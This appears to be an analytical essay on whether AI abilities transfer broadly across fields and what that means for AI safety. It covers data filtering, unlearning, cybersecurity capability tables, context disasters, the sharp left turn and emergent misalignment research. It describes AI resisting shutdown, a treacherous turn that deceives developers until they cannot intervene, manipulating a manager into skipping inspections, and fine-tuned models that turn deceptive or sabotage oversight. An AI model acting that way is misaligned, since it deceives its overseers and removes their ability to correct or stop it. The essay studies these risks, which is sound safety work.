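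The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It also relies heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

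Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in computing power stays the same, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each:

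rate of discovery ∝ √labour × √computing power for experiments

Labour must increase ninefold (3² = 9) to triple the rate of discovery without more computing power for experiments. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls this figure very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have reported informally.

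The same reasoning applies to an AI learning psychology. If the work depended on experiments to the same extent, ten times as much labour would make it only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast, which would cut the 1,000 days to about 316 instead of 100.

AI could double Anthropic's pace even though leading models can't produce a decent research paper, partly because the two findings concern different models. METR had internal data on unreleased models, while Owen and Bye, and Kirgis and colleagues, tested public ones. People at Anthropic also still contribute. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that Claude could handle incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those few decisions may be the ones that agents get wrong when they work alone. Anthropic's progress is therefore good evidence of how fast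 people and AI working together can add abilities, but weaker evidence of what AI could do without people.

Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* raises this concern while reporting that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If people have to do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI does the rest.

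### When is it worth getting better at thinking?

An AI trying to gain many new abilities could work on each in turn, or it could first improve how it thinks. Which is better depends largely on how much the fields involved have in common.

Suppose the AI wants to learn ten subjects, each of which would take 100 days. It could first spend 50 days getting better at noticing its own mistakes, which would save 20 days in each subject that depends on this skill. If all ten subjects depend on it, the AI saves 200 days. If only two do, it saves 40 and would have finished sooner by starting on the subjects straight away. Someone who believes that different fields share most of their subproblems will therefore expect the same 50 days of practice to save much more time.

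The contest forecasters offer some human evidence for high returns. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects they were asked about, and much of their success came from methods that suit almost any question, such as asking what would have to happen for the answer to be yes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, their average error fell from 0.25 at the end of the first year to 0.07 at the end of the second. But they were the best performers in the contest, so we don't know how much an ordinary forecaster would gain from the same methods.

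An AI could also use each improvement to help find the next. Suppose the first takes 100 days, and each one makes the AI 20% faster at research. If each improvement needs 10% more work than the last, the second takes 100 × 1.1 / 1.2 ≈ 92 days and the third takes 84, so progress speeds up. If each needs 30% more work, the second takes 108 days and the third takes 117, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better.

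The 20% figure depends partly on whether one believes that different tasks share subproblems. If planning and error correction are much the same in engineering as in AI research, an AI that improves at one will also improve at the other, and each improvement will speed up the search for the next. If the skills are separate, an AI could become a far better bridge designer without becoming any better at improving itself. Even then, developers could train it directly for AI research, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. The Arbital page adds that if an AI could rewrite its own methods quickly and well, that skill would be a kind of general ability, because the AI could use it to gain many others.

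The evidence on whether improvements are getting harder to find is limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the company redacted the analysis behind this finding.

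## Can developers leave one ability out and keep its relatives?

Developers might try to build an AI that lacks dangerous abilities. An objection on Arbital is that good and bad uses often need the same ability, just as driving a blue car and driving a red car do.

Developers can test whether they can leave out one ability by removing its training material and keeping everything else. The model should then lack that ability but keep the others, unless the abilities are closely related. In that case, the model may still learn the unwanted ability from related material, or developers may have to remove so much material that related abilities weaken too.

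### Removing text before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they first removed training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of terms typical of writing about biological threats. This removed 8–9% of the documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves. A model can do well on such a test without knowing the subject. On this one, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did about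 as well as guessing, but on general tests they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, said in a companion article, *Deep Ignorance*, that it was surprised that removing so much text did so little harm.

Anthropic got a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 2.9 points of its 8.7-point advantage over guessing, or a third. Its scores in ordinary chemistry, biology and programming did not fall significantly. However, even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the hazardous subjects to lose. When the researchers made their filters too strict, the model's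 scores fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, as we'd expect if these are the closest relatives of the removed subjects.

Medicine and biology are even harder to separate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. The largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities, so filtering did less harm to subjects less like medicine.

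Removing whole documents left the largest model as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual words and phrases left it only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The difference probably came from medical details in documents about other subjects, such as a news report on a war that mentions a disease. A model can learn an ability from such passing mentions. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from English web pages that quoted it.

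### How much can a model learn from related material?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give a rough figure for this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models on protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them, and compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

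When the researchers increased the unfiltered models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the models' agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models' agreement rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (95% interval 13–60%), although they had not trained on any viral proteins. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

Filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of viral fitness, meaning how well a virus survives and reproduces. This is plausibly because the same physics holds all proteins together, which makes stability a subproblem that viral and other proteins share, while fitness depends on factors specific to viruses.

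Learning about other proteins helped the models with viral ones, but learning about viral proteins hardly helped with others. One ability can therefore help a model gain a second much more than the second helps with the first. The easiest abilities to remove are specialised ones that depend on general knowledge but contribute little to it.

### Missing facts and missing skill

A lawyer who has never studied Portuguese law would fail an exam on it, but she could probably answer many of the questions with a translation of the statutes. She is missing facts, while someone who has never studied any law is also missing the skill of applying a statute to a case, and might be lost even with the translation.

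O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison between closed-book and open-book exams. They had another AI write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still use those facts when given them.

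This is limited evidence about skill, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The models had to read carefully, but they didn't have to design an experiment or work out why one had failed. The test therefore doesn't show whether a filtered model with a library would be as useful to a biologist as an unfiltered one.

A capable model may also work out some missing facts. An engineering AI that had never read about a certain bridge could calculate roughly how far it would sag under a load. But if ten enzymes look nearly the same and only one digests a certain sugar, someone may have to run an experiment to find out which. Filtering should work best for facts like the one about the enzyme, which a model can't easily derive from what it knows.

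Filtering training data seems to work much less well for tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suggest the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic. Persuasion may be similar to toxicity, though none of these experiments tried to remove it. An AI that knows what would reassure a tired manager probably knows most of what it would need to mislead him, and it could have learned this from novels and advice columns.

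### Can developers remove an ability after training?

Removing an ability from a finished model would be much cheaper than training a new model. Researchers have developed many methods for this, often called unlearning, but these methods have mostly suppressed abilities without removing them. The unlearning method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering did about as well at first, but its effect disappeared after modest further changes to the model, including some unrelated to biology. Rathi and Radford also found unlearning less durable than filtering.

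This fits the objection about red cars, since a blocked ability remains in the system. But it isn't strong evidence that the abilities are close. A person can stop speaking French without forgetting any of it, which doesn't make French inseparable from the rest of what they know. The methods may be poor at finding where a network stores what it has learned.

The effects of filtering last longer, though not indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much training costs less than $100 in computing. Their own largest protein model could regain its lost performance for about $80, using less than half a percent of the computing that originally trained it. Finding suitable material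 may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used, which also cover other hazardous subjects, cost over $200,000 to make.

How quickly a model relearns an ability is also evidence of how close it was to having it. A model that already understands proteins in general needs fairly little extra training to understand viral ones, partly because viral proteins are only a small part of the subject. Even when filtering removes an ability almost completely, the model may need little extra training to acquire it.

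*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another approach, called GRAM, which puts each sensitive subject in a separate, removable module of the network. When the model trains on text about virology, it can use everything it has already learned, but only the numbers in its virology module change. Developers can later delete that module or keep it for users they trust. The researchers made modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each can be kept or deleted, so a single training run produced 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

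According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and did not harm general performance. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, not what they could do. A model could become much worse at predicting articles about computer security and still be good at finding flaws in software.

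### Why is computer security harder to separate?

Suppose a program sets aside space for a 64-character name, then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A programmer fixing this flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice that a longer name will overwrite something else in memory. The attacker has more to do, but doesn't need any secret information that the programmer lacks. The information is in the code, which an AI model must be able to read to be useful as a programmer. The model can also run the program and see what happens.

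One experiment gives some direct evidence that harmful and harmless knowledge are closer in security than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method for marking hazardous text so that a model learns to withhold the text's contents. For biology, the researchers could keep the model generally useful by also training it on ordinary Wikipedia articles. For security, they added more than 4,000 documents from the field because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless questions.

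Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the security abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was about as good at security as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall. So Anthropic may have kept one ability from improving while others did, at least for a while.

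That did not last. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic avoided training the next two models in the series, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on security tasks. The table, based on the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), compares them with Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for security at the time.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points in open-source software where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
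| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated attacks with many stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Opus 5 closed nearly all the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws, just over half of it on the Firefox exploits, and less than a third of it on complete takeovers. This fits the earlier suggestion that practice matters more for exploiting flaws than for finding them, but Opus 5 was still far better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting them.

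The practical difference may be smaller than the table suggests. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, poorly protected company networks once inside them. Opus 5 completed one such simulated attack in eight of ten attempts.

Anthropic's approach differed from that of O'Brien and colleagues. It left out practice tasks, but Opus 5 had probably read a great deal about security during pretraining. Removing that text as well might have limited the model's security skills further. But a thorough filter would also remove many explanations of why programs fail, which a model needs to write good code.

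### Would leaving an ability out work in stronger models?

Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and the GRAM researchers all found that leaving material out made a bigger difference in larger models. In the protein experiment, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered models improved too. How dangerous a model is depends on how good it is, so a wider gap doesn't by itself show that developers can build a very capable AI with one ability missing.

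Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and filtered and unfiltered models both start at 10. The unfiltered models gain 20 points with each generation. The filtered ones gain 7, or 35% as much, which is close to the 36% that Maiwald and colleagues measured. The unfiltered models pass 60 in the third generation and the filtered ones in the eighth, so the filter only delays the danger by five generations, even though the gap between the two widens with each generation.

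The filtered models might instead stop improving at 40, because the remaining questions depend on facts they can't work out. Filtering would then prevent the danger for as long as nobody supplied those facts. The outcome depends on whether the ability consists mostly of facts or mostly of skill, so filtering has a better chance of lasting in specialised biology than in computer security.

The models in the filtering experiments were too weak to settle this. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs soon after the unfiltered one could answer half of the standard biology questions, and did not turn any of them into assistants that could reason at length or carry out a project. A much stronger model might reconstruct some of what a filter removed, or search for it online. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since written that aggressive filtering may work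 for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve."

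## Why does expecting broad transfer make a researcher more worried?

Suppose the developers of the engineering AI test it carefully, find that it knows little about people, and let it run projects with few restrictions. If learning engineering does little to improve its grasp of psychology, the test results will stay accurate for a long time. If it helps a lot, another month of engineering practice could make the results out of date, and the developers would be using precautions meant for a weaker system.

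Broad transfer makes this kind of surprise more likely, but a surprise need not be harmful. A researcher who is seriously worried usually also believes that new abilities will give the AI harmful options nobody thought to rule out, and that its good behaviour won't carry over to them. Someone can expect broad transfer and reject either belief.

### Plans that cross several fields

The imagined Go player that wakes its opponent with a phone call needs only ordinary ability outside Go. Its plan is dangerous because it combines ordinary knowledge from several fields, and a developer checking a Go program would have no reason to test its knowledge of sleep.

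Testing every field separately wouldn't cover plans that could combine several fields. A developer with tests for 20 fields has 20 sets of results, but those fields form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

An example in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* is closer to what safety researchers fear. To resist being switched off, an AI would have to know that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off switch, and that it will achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off. It would also have to use these facts to plan backwards from its goal. None of these facts belongs to an obviously dangerous subject like virology, and the AI wouldn't need to have been given a wish to survive.

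The same page uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for situations in which people can't think of all the options an AI will consider. A person can list every move in noughts and crosses, but not every way to influence a human. People might not even recognise some solutions when they saw them. Someone in the 11th century who was handed the blueprint of an air conditioner would not have known that the machine was for cooling a room.

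Researchers who think skills are separate can accept all of this and still be fairly calm, because they expect a system trained for Go or engineering to have few such plans available.

### What is a context disaster?

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes AI systems that do good while weak and do harm once more capable, even though they still make decisions the same way. It compares testing a weak AI to drawing balls from a barrel. If you draw enough balls, you can reliably predict what the rest of that barrel holds, but a stronger AI may be a different barrel.

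In the page's main example, programmers build an AI to make people smile. At first it can only do this by being useful. It later learns that tickling works, and the programmers block tickling. Then it learns enough about people to discover that heroin works too. Blocking tickling didn't prevent this because the AI still had the goal that made tickling attractive.

The engineering AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it tries to get as many of its designs approved as possible. The table gives the number of approvals the AI expects from each option and the value of the result to people, where 0 means they would have been equally well off without the AI.

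| Option | Approvals | Value to people | When the AI can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed designs | 4 | 1 | From the start |
| Careful designs | 10 | 8 | From the start |
| Talking a tired manager into skipping inspections | 15 | −20 | Once it understands psychology |

Arbital writes U for what the AI pursues, V for what people value, and Π for the set of options the AI can think of and carry out. Π₁ is the early set and Π₂ the later, wider one. A context disaster of this kind happens when:

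V(the option in Π₁ with the highest U) > 0

V(the option in Π₂ with the highest U) < 0

Here the two values are 8 and −20. The AI wanted approvals all along, and until it learned psychology, careful work was the best way to get them. Any new field can add options to Π, so a researcher who expects an AI to learn many fields at once also expects many untested options at once. Arbital adds that several context disasters might then happen together, before people have dealt with the first.

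In a second kind of context disaster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn, the AI realises that its developers would change its goal if they knew what it would eventually do, so it behaves as they want until they can no longer stop it. A third kind results from the AI thinking harder. For example, an AI that weighs each outcome by its size and probability might behave sensibly until it starts to consider extremely unlikely outcomes of enormous size, which then dominate its decisions.

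### Why not just test how the AI behaves?

The philosopher John Danaher described an objection to these worries that he considered forceful, which is that developers could test an AI rigorously in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. In a reply quoted on Arbital, Yudkowsky compares the AI to a stranger who is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you test the stranger by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills, which an honest person and a con man would both hand over.

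Suppose 10% of people who offer such deals are con men. If con men and honest people both always hand over the money, then after 100 five-dollar bills the chance that you are dealing with a con man is still 10%.

But the con man has to understand people well enough to know that you are testing him and what would reassure you. An AI that was superb at engineering and hopeless at psychology could not put on a convincing act, so tests of its behaviour would be much more informative. Whether developers can trust such tests therefore depends partly on how readily skill at engineering transfers to psychology. Language models give less reason for comfort, because pretraining teaches them a great deal about people before they practise any engineering.

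Danaher worried that if this reasoning is right, no amount of evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepts this for evidence about short-term behaviour, but thinks other evidence could help, such as a permanent record of an AI's reasoning that begins before the AI could have learned to hide anything. This seems a good answer in principle, though developers would still have to be able to read the record correctly.

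### Would a limited system be safer?

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by building an AI that lacks something important. The worry is that the developers, somebody else, or the AI itself may be able to add the missing part easily. Arbital notes that if the limits on such a system break, it could suddenly become much more capable than anyone had prepared for.

An AI that only makes predictions is often called an oracle. Supporters of oracles think that predicting well takes far fewer abilities than acting well. Critics reply that a short program could have the oracle predict the result of each of 1,000 possible actions and then carry out the best one. Some also worry that a very good predictor has to choose what to work out first, and that the part that chooses could develop its own goals. This second worry is weaker, because a system whose only goal is to make its next prediction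 accurate has little use for long-term power.

Language models give some evidence about oracles, because they began as text predictors and developers later turned them into agents. This took years of deliberate work after GPT-3, but developers didn't have to teach the agents chemistry or law again, because the agents kept most of the predictors' knowledge.

A second proposal is an AI that writes plans for people to carry out. People could read a plan and refuse to follow it, and carrying out a plan takes skills that writing one does not, such as dealing with a delivery that doesn't arrive. Someone who expects broad transfer will answer that a good planner has already thought about failed deliveries. The people reading the plan may also be unable to judge it, like the person with the air conditioner blueprint. And if the planner understands people, it could choose a plan partly because it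 would persuade them. The proposal is much safer in fields where people can check each step.

A third is to build only assistants that keep a person in the loop. Its supporters argue that a technology for helping people won't immediately be able to replace them. Whether that's true depends on what the person contributes. If the person supplies an ability the AI lacks, removing them leaves a much weaker system. If the person only approves what the AI has already worked out, removing them mostly makes the system faster, and companies will be tempted to do it. At Anthropic, people reportedly still made a small share of decisions about the direction of research in 2026, but we don't know how much worse the work would have been without them.

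### An engineer that knows nothing about minds

The fourth proposal is to deliberately build the engineer who doesn't understand psychology. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that developers prevent from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list allows. It could still be extremely good with materials and machines, but it would be less able to manipulate its programmers or guess what they hoped to see in a test, so this design deals directly with the treacherous turn.

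But people affect nearly everything an engineer works on. The load on a bridge depends on when commuters leave home, and a delivery date may depend on whether a supplier is annoyed. The AI would need a reliable way to notice whenever it was modelling a person, even indirectly. Developers could instead approve each new subject by hand, but this might be a lot of work if, as in the page's example, the AI proposed a new model of human behaviour every second. At 30 seconds each, checking those 86,400 requests a day would take 90 people working eight-hour shifts.

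The restriction would also make the AI worse at understanding what people want from it. A reader commenting on the page thought hardly anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The reader also found it hard to imagine an AI that was under control until it started thinking about people, and suggested that such a fault would indicate a deeper problem that would cause trouble in another way.

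This design will seem more natural to someone who believes skills are separate, since they would expect an engineering AI to know no psychology unless somebody added it. That may well be true of an AI trained only on physics and materials. It is much less plausible for a language model, because filtering out all the text that teaches it about people would leave very little to train on. Even an engineering AI that was successfully limited might later learn psychology on its own.

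### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares combines many of these worries in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that one day a team's AI will start to generalise so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He predicts that its good behaviour will not generalise in the same way. He calls this event the sharp left turn.

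He illustrates it with a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that the staff describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities improve far beyond its training. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works, but its training to accept being shut down fails, because it now understands that it can't achieve its goal if it is shut down.

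Soares thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing similar pulls an AI towards wanting what people want. Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that reality "hits back" at false beliefs. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will sooner or later see a beam bend. But if an AI wants its bridge designs approved when its developers wanted safe bridges, and the two have always gone together in training, no similar failure will correct it.

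If fields share many subproblems, practice in any of them improves abilities that are useful in all of them, but it may do nothing to correct the AI's goals. This is the most direct reason for someone who expects broad transfer to worry more.

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and hunger and a desire for sex were among the traits it produced. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. Soares adds that the turn doesn't require an AI to improve itself, because humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

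He admits that his prediction is hard to check, because he expects little further warning before the turn. He doesn't count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain levels of ability without a turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022 without a collapse in behaviour as complete as the one he describes. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because he never said how capable a system would have to be for the turn to happen.

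### Does human evolution tell us anything about AI?

Quintin Pope, a critic of Soares's argument, thinks researchers should drop the comparison with evolution altogether. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that humans advanced suddenly because their culture preserved some of what individuals learned. Nearly everything an animal learns is otherwise lost when it dies, a problem he says AI developers don't have.

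By Pope's rough calculation, a brain that makes two small changes a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their children, culture would still move about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't throw away nearly all of what their systems learn, so Pope sees no similar source of sudden progress for AI.

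He also denies that the condom example shows goals failing to generalise. Each modern person learned from scratch in the modern world, rather than on the African savanna before moving to a city, so they are more like a new model trained on new data.

Pope still thinks AI could progress rapidly, either by speeding up AI research or by collecting its own training data. But he expects the gains to be less general, because he sees no reason for a sudden jump in every field without new data. He expects that people will be able to experiment along the way and that most alignment methods will keep working with ordinary adjustments, as he thinks they have through earlier advances in AI.

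In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that being able to explain a historical case doesn't make it irrelevant. If it did, we would have to discard nearly every argument from history. Pope's explanation is also somewhat doubtful. Many animals pass on useful things besides genes, such as the skills a parent teaches or the dam a beaver leaves behind. If this was such an easy way to advance, it is odd that only one species got so far.

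Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the speed of human progress. It is a weaker reason to think an AI's goals will survive when it gets new options, because showing that would require evidence about how AI systems learn goals.

### Could good behaviour generalise further than abilities?

Beren Millidge has argued the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, summarises his reasoning: it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to things that neither it nor anyone else could yet do.

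If this is right, broad transfer is much less frightening. The engineering AI might learn from the same reading both how to manipulate a tired manager and that the manager would hate it. But the ability to know what people want isn't enough, because the AI must also care about it. Soares would say that a very capable AI will understand our preferences perfectly well but may still pursue something else.

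Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison for training an AI. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a minor goddess who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them a taste for sugar, a fear of pain and a liking for exploring, tested them in Africa, and went away. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. Human brains have hardly changed, but people have used them to build a world where her design has effects she never tested for.

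Byrnes argues that humans did this by coming up with ideas, keeping those that made sense, and building on them without end. An AI that could do all three in any field would also keep creating new situations for itself. In early 2025, he thought publicly available models could do this only to a very small degree.

AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but Byrnes had already treated fields where a computer can check the work, such as mathematical proof, as a special case. He was more interested in fields where people have to judge whether an idea makes sense. The agents whose research papers human reviewers rejected in 2026 were weak at this kind of judgement. His description of what is missing has therefore held up better in open-ended research than in mathematics.

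Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. People who examine each new idea as it comes up can tell the AI what they think of it, but an AI that works alone for months may reach questions that nobody's preferences had covered. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects people to build AI that works alone. He would still bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run.

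### What happened when researchers trained models to give bad advice?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues tested how far bad behaviour spreads by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make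 money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out why, the researchers compared activity inside the network before and after training. They found a pattern that was most active on text about morally questionable characters, and called it the "toxic persona." Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved its behavior. The training seems to have made the model act like a kind of character it had learned in pretraining.

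Other researchers dispute parts of this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the effect by how models generalise from data, without describing the models as if they had personalities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the view that the relevant pattern exists before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn to misbehave in only one field, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. It also reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect.

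*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice makes them recommend harmful things. It also warns that common measurements change a lot with the judge and the cut-off, and don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

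### Which side does emergent misalignment help?

These experiments are not evidence that abilities transfer, because GPT-4o already knew what a Ponzi scheme was. Training on bad car advice changed only its willingness to recommend one. Someone who believes engineering and psychology are separate skills can accept these results without changing their mind.

The results do support people who expect unpleasant surprises, because the experts in the survey assumed that narrow training would have narrow effects, and developers might have assumed the same. The results also suggest that behaviour can be fairly easy to disturb, which fits Soares's claim that it is shallow.

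But the spread of bad behaviour from cars to politics can also support Pope and Millidge's view, because good behaviour may spread just as widely. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. They also found no broad misalignment after training that rewarded models for cheating on real coding tasks, although those models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

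None of the experiments tests the central claim of the sharp left turn, because the models were about as capable after training as before. A closer test would be to teach a model good behaviour in some fields, give it a large new ability, and check whether it still behaves well when using that ability. Until someone does this with a large enough gain in ability, emergent misalignment is better evidence that behaviour generalises broadly than that it generalises worse than ability.

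### What does this mean for testing?

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks that include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a particular field at which the company says it will take stronger precautions. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in computer security. Setting thresholds field by field works well if developers know which fields are dangerous and have time to act between tests.

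How early a company should act depends on how fast it thinks an ability could grow:

warning level = dangerous level − fastest likely daily gain × days needed to notice and respond

Suppose a score of 60 in some field would be dangerous, and a company tests its model every 80 days and needs 10 days to respond to a result. The score could then rise for 90 days before the response is in place. If the company expects a rise of at most 0.1 points a day, it can wait to act until the model scores 51. If it thinks transfer from other fields could raise the score by 0.5 points a day, it has to act at 15, when the model may still be nearly useless in that field. If it tested every 10 days instead, it could wait until 50. A company that expects broad transfer therefore has to test much more often, or restrict many models that would never have become dangerous.

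A company that expects broad transfer also has to test more fields. Suppose it updates its model 12 times a year, each time aiming to improve two of 20 fields. Testing only those two takes 24 sets of tests a year, while testing all 20 takes 240. Someone who thinks skills are separate will see most of the extra tests as a waste. The experiments in which practice at mathematics hardly improved logic give some support to that view.

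A compromise that requires less testing may be to retest everything only when an ordinary skill like programming jumps unexpectedly, since models that are good in one field tend to be good in others. This would have been useful for Claude Mythos Preview if Anthropic is right that general improvements produced its skill at attacking software. It would miss an ability that came from practice in one unusual field.

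Separate thresholds can also miss plans that combine several fields. Tests of whole tasks, like the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack, are better at finding them. To detect abilities that a system gains while in use, testers would also have to give it tools, notes and plenty of time.

Emergent misalignment gives developers a reason to test a model's behaviour again after any further training, even on a harmless subject like car repair. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did, so it could be useful to look inside the network as well as ask it questions.

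Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts it can make anyone very confident. He points out that he has seen an enormous amount of human behaviour and is still deeply unsure what humanity will be like in the future. He thinks supervising AI while it works could make a bigger difference. But supervisors have to understand what they are watching, and someone hired to check bridge designs may not notice when a message to the client has become manipulative.

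## Does this belief explain which researchers are worried?

The Arbital page on general intelligence states as an observed fact that people who believe more strongly in general intelligence also expect higher returns when an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. It says only that it would make sense for the same people to worry more about sudden gains in capability.

The page gives reasons for both claims but no survey, names or numbers. Yudkowsky, who probably wrote it, had spent years arguing with people about AI, so he may well have noticed a real pattern. But people who argue with Yudkowsky are an unrepresentative sample of researchers, and he may have more easily remembered the ones who fitted his theory.

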